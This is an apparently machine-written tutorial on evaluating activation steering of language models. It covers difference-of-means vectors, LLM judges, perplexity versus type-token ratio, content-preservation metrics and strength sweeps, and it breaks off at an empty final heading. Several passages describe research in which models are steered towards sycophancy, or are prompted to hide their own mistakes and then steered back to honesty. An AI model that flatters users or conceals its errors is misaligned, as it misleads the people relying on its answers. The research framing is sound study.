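# Reporting the trade-off between target fidelity, coherence and content preservation when steering language models

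## What steering changes, and the three things to measure

Activation steering controls a large language model's text by altering numbers inside the model while it generates. The model's weights and the user's request stay the same. Researchers have steered models towards topics, towards traits such as flattery, away from toxic language, and towards the style of particular authors. Stronger steering usually brings the text closer to the target, but past some point the text also starts to repeat itself, stop making sense or drift away from the question. Evaluators therefore measure three things together: how strongly the output shows the target, whether it makes sense, and whether it keeps the content it was supposed to carry.

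### The steering operation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, each token's list has 1,600 entries.

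Steering adds another list of numbers to the residual stream at a chosen layer. If h stands for a token's activations there, v for the steering vector and α for the steering strength, then

h' = h + αv

and the layers above receive h' in place of h. At α = 0 nothing changes, a larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

The steering vector usually comes from examples. Researchers run the model on texts that show the target property and on texts that lack it, record the activations at the chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

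v = (mean activations, texts with the property) − (mean activations, texts without it)

This method is called the difference of means. Suppose, for simplicity, that activations had only two entries. If the texts with the property average (4, 1) and the texts without it average (1, 2), then v = (3, −1). A token at (2, 2) moves to (3.5, 1.5) when α = 0.5 and to (8, 0) when α = 2. The second position is far from both averages, which suggests that strong steering may degrade the output because the upper layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

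The recipe relies on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. The texts without the property can be arbitrary texts that happen to lack it or texts that express its opposite. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) treats these as two distinct constructions. For example, a vector for formal writing could come from contrasting formal texts with ordinary prose or with slang.

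Early steering methods needed very few examples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the single prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", and the steered model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

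A vector computed from a single pair is noisy, so in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, leaving little besides the behaviour to separate them. The researchers added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. At a multiplier of 2, a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) made Llama 2 endorse a user's plan to eat only dessert, while at −2 the model declined to recommend it. Both human readers and GPT-4 judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, so the researchers limited the range.

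Values of α from different papers are not on the same scale. Panickssery and colleagues multiplied the averaged difference by α without rescaling it. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) first rescaled the difference-of-means vector to length one, then set α to a steering factor times the largest activation observed for the concept. A strength of 2 could therefore be large under one convention and very small under another.

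### Prompting and fine-tuning towards the same target

Prompting and fine-tuning are older ways of getting the same result as steering. Prompting puts an instruction into the model's input. AxBench's prompting baseline used a language model to turn each concept into a prompt, then placed that prompt before the user's request. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on texts that show the target. It can update all the weights or, in variants that need less compute, such as LoRA, train only a small set of added ones.

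Prompting works with any model that accepts text, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders have only for models with published weights. Fine-tuning takes the most computation, though the gap is modest at small scale. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, and under five minutes on one GPU to build a steering vector.

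For measurement, the more important difference is that steering lets the evaluator adjust the strength of a behaviour continuously. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit mechanism for this. A given prompt yields one operating point (one setting with its scores), while a steering vector yields as many as the evaluator chooses to test.

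Combining a system prompt with a steering vector can also work better than using either alone. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction from its developers, Llama 2 13B gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. Other behaviours responded less. The sycophancy vector alone lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it.

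### Target fidelity, coherence and content preservation

Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive on a windowsill, and a researcher steers the model towards the topic of the sea. The answers and scores below are invented, and the scores run from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Steering strength | Answer | Target fidelity | Coherence | Content preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Give it six hours of light a day and water it when the top of the soil feels dry. | 0 | 2 | 2 |
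| Moderate | Stand the pot where light pours in like a tide, and water it once the soil is as dry as sand above the waterline. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive | The sea the waves the sea salt of the sea the waves sea. | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Target fidelity is how strongly the output shows the intended topic, trait or style. Coherence is whether the text as a whole makes sense. It includes fluency, which is how natural and grammatical the sentences are, but a text can be fluent without being coherent, as in "Basil enjoys the harbour. Therefore Tuesday is deeper than salt." Content preservation is whether the reader still gets the intended information, in this example how to look after basil.

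Coherence and content preservation can fail separately. Suppose someone asks how to save a dying plant, and a model steered toward the sea answers, "The sea covers most of the planet, and its tides follow the moon." The answer is coherent and on target, but it doesn't help with the plant. It would count as a success in a report that gave only target fidelity and coherence.

In real results, all three measures change at once, by smaller amounts. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a language model from Meta, away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112. Its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and the relevance of its continuations to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329.

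### What counts as content

Before steering, researchers in text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style, already judged systems on style accuracy, content preservation and fluency. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the field's traditional dimensions. The trade-off is also older than steering. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) reports that content scores fall as style accuracy rises, and attributes this mainly to the entanglement of style and content, since a writer's subject influences the choice of words.

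In rewriting, content preservation means keeping the meaning of the source text. When "The kid is freaking out" becomes "That child is distressed", an evaluator can compare the two sentences. Even with a source text, the judgment depends on what counts as style. Mukherjee and Dušek also list "The food is tasteless" becoming "The food is delicious" as sentiment transfer. This reverses the diner's meaning, and it counts as faithful only because the task treats the opinion as style and the food as content.

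Open generation has no source text, so content preservation is measured against the request. AxBench scores how well the response relates to the instruction. Yang and colleagues call their version Instruction Relevance and score an unrelated response 0, a minimal or indirect relation 1, and a clear and direct one 2. Relevance is a modest standard, since a response to a question about basil care would earn full marks even if it recommended harmful daily overwatering.

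A looser proxy is whether the model has kept its general abilities, usually tested with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject and found that their vectors had no significant effect on the average probability of the correct answer. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, object that recognising facts has little to do with typical steering goals such as style or persona, and that the multiple-choice format cannot detect changes in how a model writes. The objection is a good one, because a steered model could pick the right letter every time and still answer the basil question with a string of waves. MMLU can detect damage to the model's knowledge, but it cannot replace a check on the answers themselves.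 Yang and colleagues accordingly report it separately from Instruction Relevance.

### LLM judges, perplexity and the harmonic mean

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most steering evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs against a written rubric. In AxBench, the judge gives each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the fluency prompt contains only the response, the instruction prompt contains the response and the user's request, and the concept prompt contains the response and the concept. Using separate prompts keeps each score from influencing the others, but the fluency score can't show whether the response answers the right question.

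Other judges rate coherence as a whole. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the judge sees both the question and the answer and gives a score from 0 to 100. One version of the prompt adds that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 if it is coherent. Two papers that both report "quality" may therefore have had their judges rate quite different things, and readers can tell only from the rubric.

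Perplexity is a cheaper stand-in for fluency, common in style transfer and in steering. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

where the sum runs over the tokens and p is the probability the scoring model gave to each. If every token had probability 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if every token had probability 1/2, it is 2. Lower values mean more predictable text. Macocco and colleagues compute it with an outside model, because steering may have distorted the steered model's own probabilities in unknown ways. Predictable and well written are different properties, however, and repetitive text can score very well, one of several reasons to check each measure before relying on it.

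To rank methods, researchers often merge the three judge scores into one. AxBench uses the harmonic mean. With C for the concept score, I for the instruction score and F for fluency,

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and the overall score is 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 average 1.33 but have a harmonic mean of 0. (Macocco and colleagues describe AxBench's score as a geometric average; Wu and colleagues' own text specifies the harmonic mean.)

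The formula is appealing because a high score on one measure cannot make up for a failure on another. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steers models towards using analogies, adopts it to penalise responses that stuff in keywords at the expense of readability or the task. Its scores run from 1 to 5, so the penalty is milder. A response with 5 for analogy and 1 for everything else gets 1.36, compared with an ordinary average of 2.33. The formula penalises a missing target just as heavily. The weak basil answer is good advice, but it scores 0 overall, the same as the excessive one. Separate scores preserve that difference. They are also needed to find the Pareto frontier, the set of operating points for which no other point is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

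### Targets that only examples can convey

A prompt can name "the sea" and most AxBench concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but one author's style is harder to put into words. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, argue that style lies in the interplay of word choice, sentence rhythm, organisation and perspective, and that a verbal description loses the fine patterns that make a writer recognisable. Their target is therefore an exemplar, such as a short text or several recent posts by the author. The model must rewrite a source text to match the exemplar's style while keeping the source's meaning.

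Difference of means suits such a target because it works from example texts and doesn't require naming what they share. Tran and colleagues prompt a model to paraphrase the exemplar while reversing one aspect of its style, for instance by making figurative language literal. They then subtract the average activations of four such paraphrases from the exemplar's activations. The paraphrases keep roughly the same content as the exemplar, so the content largely cancels, leaving a direction for that aspect. Tran and colleagues merge the directions for several aspects into one steering vector. The subtraction isolates tone reliably, but the directions for structure and perspective tend to include other aspects too.

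A prompt can also contain the exemplar. Tran and colleagues tested this on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and found that simple prompting earned high style scores largely by copying the exemplar's wording. Methods that first described the style in words avoided the copying but matched the style less well. Larger models might do better from a description, but copying matters for measurement with any model, because the output has to keep the meaning of the source text without borrowing the exemplar's words.

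## Choosing and checking the three measures

Evaluators can score target fidelity, coherence and content preservation with an LLM judge, a trained classifier or a formula, and the results often disagree. Comparing the scores with human ratings shows which ones to trust, but researchers in text style transfer often skipped that comparison. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that 33 used at least one automatic metric with no validation against human ratings, while 21 had no human evaluation at all. The papers used 35 different metrics for content preservation, only 15 of which had any validation. These counts overstate how much validation was done, because the review treated a metric validated on one task, such as changing sentiment, as valid for all the others.

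Style-transfer systems usually return competent sentences, whereas strong steering can make a model repeat the same word over and over. A metric that matches human ratings of competent sentences may fail on such repetition, so evaluators have to check it on steered text.

### Checking an LLM judge on steered text

Macocco and colleagues carried out such a check while studying how to make models write about a chosen concept. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. They tested each in a base form, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned form, trained further to follow requests. The methods included steering, prompting and fine-tuning, and the 60 concepts were everyday ones such as carrot, sock and golf. For every combination of model, method and concept, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from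 generic prompts such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a story". OLMo2-32B, which was not one of the models tested, then scored each text from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and instruction following.

To test this judge, the researchers scored 1,200 of the texts themselves. They followed the judge's instructions and did not know which model or method had produced each text. They then calculated linear kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

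κ = 1 − (average gap between human and judge) / (average gap expected by chance)

The gap is the difference between the two scores, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Measure | Same score | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
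| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |

The kappa is lower for fluency than for concept, even though human and judge gave identical scores slightly more often on fluency and rarely differed by two points on it. Their average gap was 0.17 for fluency and 0.21 for concept. The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced average gaps of about 0.44 for fluency and 0.96 for concept. Fluency scores must therefore have clustered around one value, which makes agreement by luck more likely. A kappa is hard to interpret without the agreement counts, and the counts alone would have made the fluency judge look better than it was.

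Agreement between the humans and the judge was weakest on instruction following, largely because of 176 cases where the humans gave 1 and the judge gave 2. In most of these, the model had elaborated on the prompt without carrying it out. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief". The published rubric assigns a score of 1 to this kind of response, so the judge apparently failed to apply a rule in its own prompt. Once the researchers allowed for this mismatch, agreement came close to that on the other measures.

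Human raters disagree, which limits how well any judge can do. On 30 texts that all the raters scored, their average pairwise kappa was 0.82. The judge nearly reached that level on concept but fell well short on fluency. The raters wrote the paper themselves, so people with no stake in the study might have agreed less.

### Measuring target fidelity

When the target is a topic, embedding similarity is an alternative to a judge that takes less compute. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how close they are. Macocco and colleagues compared the embedding of each concept's name with the embedding of the generated text. The similarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they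 match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For removing toxic language, a classifier reached 0.96.

These correlations come from 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method. They support using embedding similarity to rank methods, but it can still give misleading scores for individual texts. A text that repeated "Carrots are carrot" scored 0.60 against the concept "carrot", while two sensible sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A scored 0.54. If the score rises as the text degenerates, it could peak at a steering strength where the output is useless.

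An author's style needs a different comparison, since the evaluator wants to ignore the subject. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, the researchers use three embedding models designed to represent style with as little influence from topic as possible. For each one they calculate

Towards = (1 + cos(output, exemplar)) / 2

Away = (1 − cos(output, source)) / 2

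Towards measures how close the output's style is to the exemplar's, and Away measures how far it has moved from the source's. An output whose embedding is unrelated to the exemplar's has a cosine of 0 and a Towards score of 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than no resemblance. Away can also rise when steering makes the text incoherent, because gibberish doesn't resemble the source's style either. Away is therefore meaningful only alongside Towards and a fluency score.

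Researchers can test a style metric before trusting it. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), each test item has a reference text, a matching text and a non-matching one. The metric passes if it scores the matching text as closer to the reference, which random guessing would do half the time. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) compares metrics with human ratings in ten languages. It also compares the output with a style sample to judge style and with the content source to judge factual accuracy, since a single reference would mix the two.

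LLM judges can assess style better than most formulas, but their accuracy depends heavily on the model. Mukherjee and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of rewrites that changed a text's sentiment. In English, GPT-4's style scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ones. (Pearson correlation also runs from −1 to 1, and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.) Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a correlation of only 0.16 in English, and slightly negative correlations in Hindi and Bengali. When the researchers asked it for a yes-or-no answer instead of a rating, the English figure rose to 0.49. Good results with one judge are therefore weak evidence that another judge will do well, or even that the same judge will do well with a different question.

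### Why perplexity fails as a measure of fluency

Ostheimer and colleagues' survey found that 40 of the 45 style-transfer papers that measured fluency automatically used perplexity, although earlier comparisons with human ratings had given conflicting results. Macocco and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0 between perplexity and judged fluency, compared with 0.81 for the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words.

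Perplexity is an unreliable measure of coherence because both fluent and broken text can score low, and both nonsense and original writing can score high. When steered towards carrots, SmolLM3 wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again. After one or two repetitions the next word is almost certain, so the text gets a low perplexity. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". This is a good sentence, but it gets a high perplexity because a language model could not easily predict "whisper" or "sock" there.

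The type-token ratio easily separates these two outputs. Two repetitions of the carrot sentence contain 20 words but only 6 different ones, a ratio of 0.30. The sock sentence has 12 different words out of 13, a ratio of 0.92. The table gives the same ratio for four other outputs whose perplexity Macocco and colleagues report.

| Output | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.17 |
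| Two plain sentences on carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a young rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity, and a short, grammatical question has the highest, partly because a short text gives the scoring model little context for its predictions.

Macocco and colleagues caution that the type-token ratio works well on current steering methods, which typically fail by repeating the target, but may miss subtler damage from future ones. The ratio ignores word order, so shuffling the sock sentence into nonsense would leave it at 0.92. Longer texts tend to score lower because they reuse common words such as "the", so evaluators should compare texts of similar length. The 0.81 is a correlation with the judge's fluency scores, and the judge agreed only moderately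 with people.

Their own result gives little support to their suggestion that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, because the zero correlation came from averages over models and methods. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that, in style transfer, no version of perplexity had a correlation above 0.23 with human fluency ratings in any of three languages. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was higher on sentiment rewrites, at 0.43 in English, but only 0.16 when the task was to remove toxic language.

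Some researchers keep perplexity and add a check for repetition. *RangeSWA* (2026), which concerns the generation of long texts, reports it together with the share of repeated four-word sequences and the variety of the vocabulary. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two ideas in one formula:

fluency-diversity rate = D² / ln(perplexity)

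Here D is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct. The repeated carrot phrase has 17 such sequences, of which 3 are distinct, so D is 0.18 and the rate is about 0.02. Every sequence in the rabbit sentence is distinct, which gives a rate of 0.35. The formula ranks the two texts correctly, whereas perplexity alone reverses their order. It still penalises unusual wording, since higher perplexity lowers the rate.

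### How the wording of a rubric decides what it measures

An LLM judge avoids the repetition problem if its rubric mentions repetition. In the fluency prompt for AxBench, Wu and colleagues instruct the judge to give incomprehensible or repetitive text a score of 0, but also to focus only on fluency, "disregarding its completeness, relevance, coherence with any broader context, or informativeness". Their concept prompt likewise excludes grammar and logical coherence, and their instruction prompt covers only whether the text and the request share a topic.

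Because of these exclusions, none of the three scores measures whether the text makes sense as a whole. A judge that followed the fluency prompt literally would have to accept a series of well-formed sentences that contradict each other. If the sentences also mentioned the concept and stayed on the topic of the request, the response could get the top score on all three measures.

Wu and colleagues scored the concept and the instruction separately because, when they tried a single prompt that covered both, the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added a fluency score because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments related to the concept and the request.

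Separate prompts don't guarantee sensible scores either. Wu and colleagues show a strongly steered answer to a question about natural selection, with "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" as the target concept. The answer describes laughter, picnics and a gentle breeze but never discusses evolution, and they label it fluent but irrelevant. Its ratings are 0 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, nearly the opposite of what a reader would expect. The previous example has the same three ratings, so this may be a copying error. Either way, reading a few dozen outputs beside their scores would reveal such cases.

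Other researchers have changed the wording, and with it the measure:

- *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) rewrites AxBench's rubrics for complete responses, since the originals refer to a "sentence fragment". Its fluency prompt adds that a response may stop mid-sentence because of a length limit, and that this is not a defect. Without the note, a judge might penalise every long answer.
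- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one quality score from 0 to 2 for fluency, coherence and readability. This score can catch a contradiction, but a low value doesn't reveal whether the grammar or the logic failed.
- *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) replaces the scales with three labels: normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. The last label identifies broken text directly, although a text that is both corrupted and full of the concept has to go under one label or the other.

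Whether the judge gives its score before or after its explanation can matter. Wu and colleagues found that scores improved considerably when the judge wrote the explanation first. Macocco and colleagues found closer agreement with people when the score came first, which also cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10. The two teams used different judge models, and neither gives figures for the comparison, so an evaluator has to try both orders.

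### Content preservation when the style is supposed to change

The most common way to measure content preservation in a rewriting task is to calculate the similarity between the source and the output. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that the two texts share. Embedding similarity compares their meanings more loosely. BERTScore falls between these two metrics because it matches individual words by their embeddings, so synonyms still count as matches.

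All three have the same problem, because changing the style means changing the words. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) gives the example of making the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. One rewrite is "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch", and another is "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". The first keeps the facts despite a grammatical error, but only 3 of its 12 words appear in the source. The second replaces one of the two people at lunch, yet 6 of its 11 words appear in the source. Word overlap therefore favours the rewrite with the factual error. Embeddings reduce this effect but don't remove it, because they also reflect the change in tone.

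Pauli and colleagues then tested how often this matters. They collected existing datasets in which people had rated the output of real style-transfer systems, and built a new set of 500 rewrites. Each source sentence in the new set has one rewrite with a large style change and intact content, and one with a smaller style change and a deliberate content error. Three people rated each rewrite. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each metric and the human ratings of content preservation. The first column is an average over five datasets.

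| Metric | Output of real systems | New set with deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

BERTScore looks like the best choice on the output of real systems, where the judge offers no advantage, but the judge is the only metric in the table that works on the new set. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the successful rewrites from real systems happened to stay close to the source, so similarity and quality were correlated. The judge does better on the new set because its prompt contains the source, the output and the intended style, so it can discount changes that the style required.

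The new set is deliberately hard, so its near-zero correlations exaggerate how badly similarity metrics do in ordinary use. The result still matters for steering, because increasing the strength moves the style further from the source and makes content errors more likely, and both lower the similarity score. A falling curve would look the same whether the model was only changing the style as intended or also losing the meaning.

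Large judge models are better at separating these causes but are far from perfect. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings of content preservation in English was 0.42 for sentiment changes and 0.46 for removing toxic language. Simple embedding similarity reached 0.54 and 0.28, and BLEU 0.24 and 0.14. GPT-4 was more consistent across the two tasks, though embedding similarity did better on sentiment.

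Pauli and colleagues also propose a method for smaller models. They give a model the source sentence with three different instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token in the output, they keep the highest of the three probabilities, then average the logarithms:

C = (1/n) × Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

A token that is unlikely under all three instructions probably introduces new content and lowers the score. With an 8-billion-parameter model, C had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings on the new set, well above those of the similarity metrics. On the set's sentiment rewrites, however, C's correlation was close to zero.

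In open generation, evaluators compare the output with the request. Macocco and colleagues found that the embedding similarity between the two had a correlation of 0.83 with judged instruction following, but that it could be high even when the model didn't follow the request. When asked to "Tell a secret", one model replied, "I don't have secrets to share." The reply is on topic but refuses the request, so its similarity is high and its instruction score is low. A judge is the better main measure here, as long as its rubric scores whether the response answers the request and not merely whether the two share a topic.

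### Validating the measures before using them

Recent steering papers differ widely in how thoroughly they check their judges. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with one human rater on 50 outputs and reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of about 0.70. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* also uses one rater, whose labels matched the judge's in 94% of cases. With a single rater, nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge rather than the person. For *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 23 people rated 296 outputs, and their scores ranked the steering methods in the same order as the judge did. This is stronger evidence for the ranking, but a judge can rank methods correctly while making many mistakes on individual texts.

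A sound check need not be large. The following steps cover the main risks:

1. Choose a main score for each measure and write down what it should penalise. For coherence, use a judge that sees the request as well as the answer. For rewriting, give the judge the source and the intended style. Add the type-token ratio or a count of repeated phrases as a cheap second check on fluency.
2. Draw texts for human rating from every steering strength, including zero and the strongest. A random sample of mostly fluent outputs contains too few failures to show whether the judge can recognise them.
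3. Add some texts whose correct score is obvious, such as one sentence repeated ten times, a good answer with its words shuffled, a fluent answer to a different question and a rewrite with one fact changed.
4. Ask at least two people to rate the texts with the judge's own rubric, without knowing the method or the strength. Have them all rate a shared subset, so that their agreement with each other provides a benchmark for the judge.
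5. Calculate agreement separately for each measure, and separately for weak and strong steering. If agreement is poor, revise the rubric and test it again on new texts, since a rubric adjusted to fit one sample will look better on that sample than elsewhere.
6. Report the judge model, the full prompts, the number of texts and raters, the agreement among the raters, and the agreement between raters and judge, with the number of texts at each size of gap.

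## Sweeping the steering strength

A strength sweep generates and scores text at a series of steering strengths to show how fast the target appears and where the text starts to fail. The evaluator first puts the steering vectors on a common scale and chooses strengths from zero up to the point where the text visibly breaks down. The evaluator then generates text at each strength with the same prompts and settings, and scores each output for target fidelity, coherence and content preservation. The evaluator adds more strengths where the scores change fast.

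### A common scale for the strengths

The range of strengths worth testing depends on how the vector is scaled. Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked up the dominant tokens at a strength of 200 for raw difference-of-means vectors and 2,000 for vectors rescaled to length one. If a raw vector has length 5 and a typical activation at the same layer has length 50, adding the raw vector once is a strength of 1 for the raw vector, 5 for the rescaled vector, and 0.1 as a fraction of the activation's length.

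| Convention | What α = 1 adds | Strength that adds a vector of length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of means | The gap between the two averages (5) | 2 |
| Unit length | A vector of length 1 | 10 |
| Multiple of typical activation size | A vector as long as a typical activation (50) | 0.2 |

The last convention suits comparisons between layers and models, whose activations differ in size. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) uses it, rescaling each vector to length one and then multiplying it by the average activation length at that layer, measured over 512 unsteered answers. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the average activation.

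The gap between the two average activations is a better unit for judging how far steering pushes a model past its ordinary behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scale their vectors this way in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt telling it to hide its own mistakes, then steered it back towards honesty with a strength of 4. This moves an average dishonest activation by four gaps, which puts it three gaps beyond the average honest one.

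Even with a shared vector, α can mean different things in different methods. Herbster and colleagues also tested two methods that steer only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves each of these tokens to a point α standard deviations beyond the honest average, and the other reflects it across the boundary by an amount that α scales. For honesty, they chose α = 36 for the first and α = 4 for the second. These values don't show which method steers more strongly, so a chart comparing methods should plot their scores against each other and use α only to label the points.

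### Choosing the grid

The grid needs an unsteered baseline, because the model already has some target fidelity and makes some mistakes without steering. An evaluator should run this baseline through the same pipeline as the other points. Setting α to zero does not always turn steering off. In the method that moves tokens to a point beyond the honest average, α = 0 still moves every dishonest token to that average, so the baseline needs a separate run.

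The highest strength in the grid should be one where the text plainly fails. Scherbakov and colleagues show how much this strength varies. They steered three models towards each concept in 1,035 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness, using vectors built from paired stories that a language model had written, one for each concept. They tested strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and flagged a response as degenerate if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The table shows the share of responses flagged at 0.5, at each model's best layer.

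| Model | Towards the concept | Towards its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6% | 1.9% |

All three models were steered at the same relative strength, but Qwen's answers degenerated about 25 times as often as Gemma's. Models can therefore differ in fragility even when strengths are on a common scale. A grid that stops at 0.5 reaches breakdown for Qwen but, judging by repetition, stops well short of it for Gemma. Positive and negative steering also differ, so negative strengths need their own sweep.

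Nobody knows the breakdown point in advance, so the first pass should cover a wide range. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026), which studies why the same vector steers well in some contexts and badly in others, used 14 strengths from 0.4 to 100. Multiplying by about 1.5 at each step covers that range in 14 points. Equal steps would put nearly all the points above 8, but the useful strengths may be lower.

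The second pass adds strengths where the scores change steeply. If coherence is 1.8 out of 2 at α = 2 and 0.4 at α = 4, it could fall gradually or abruptly between them, and the best strength probably lies in that interval. The evaluator can run α = 3 and keep halving the interval until neighbouring points differ by no more than the noise in the scores. The finer sweep matters most for uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token. Herbster and colleagues found that its performance fell sharply with small changes in strength or layer, while their selective methods worked over a wider range.

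### Keeping everything else fixed

A sweep isolates the effect of strength only if nothing else changes between points. Scherbakov and colleagues had each model answer the same 24 neutral prompts per concept pair, with and without steering. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and a limit of 768 new tokens, so they differed only in the added vector.

Greedy decoding removes random variation but is prone to loops, so the repetition rates in the table might be lower with sampling. Sampling is closer to how people use chatbots, but it needs more outputs to average out the randomness. Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. Evaluators should use the same decoding method for the baseline and the steered model.

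Where the vector is added matters as much as its strength. Herbster and colleagues ran each setting twice, once adding the vector to every token, including the prompt, and once adding it only to the tokens the model generated. A judge scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Uniform steering of Llama 3.3 70B | Target score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, α = 4, all tokens | 75 | 89 |
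| Honesty, α = 4, generated tokens only | 38 | 91 |
| Compassion, α = 2, all tokens | 78 | 87 |
| Compassion, α = 2, generated tokens only | 62 | 93 |

With the same vector, layer and strength, steering the prompt as well as the generated text nearly doubled the honesty score. Two sweeps that differ in whether they steer the prompt would produce different curves for what looks like the same method.

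The choice of prompts matters because one vector can have opposite effects in different contexts. Shafran and Geva measured how closely a vector aligned with the change that would most promote the concept at a given point in a text, and found that adding a poorly aligned vector could suppress the concept. Averaging over prompts hides such reversals, so the results of a sweep should also include the spread across prompts at each strength. Some methods don't use a shared strength. Tran and colleagues, for example, search for a strength for each input.

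### The curves that theory predicts

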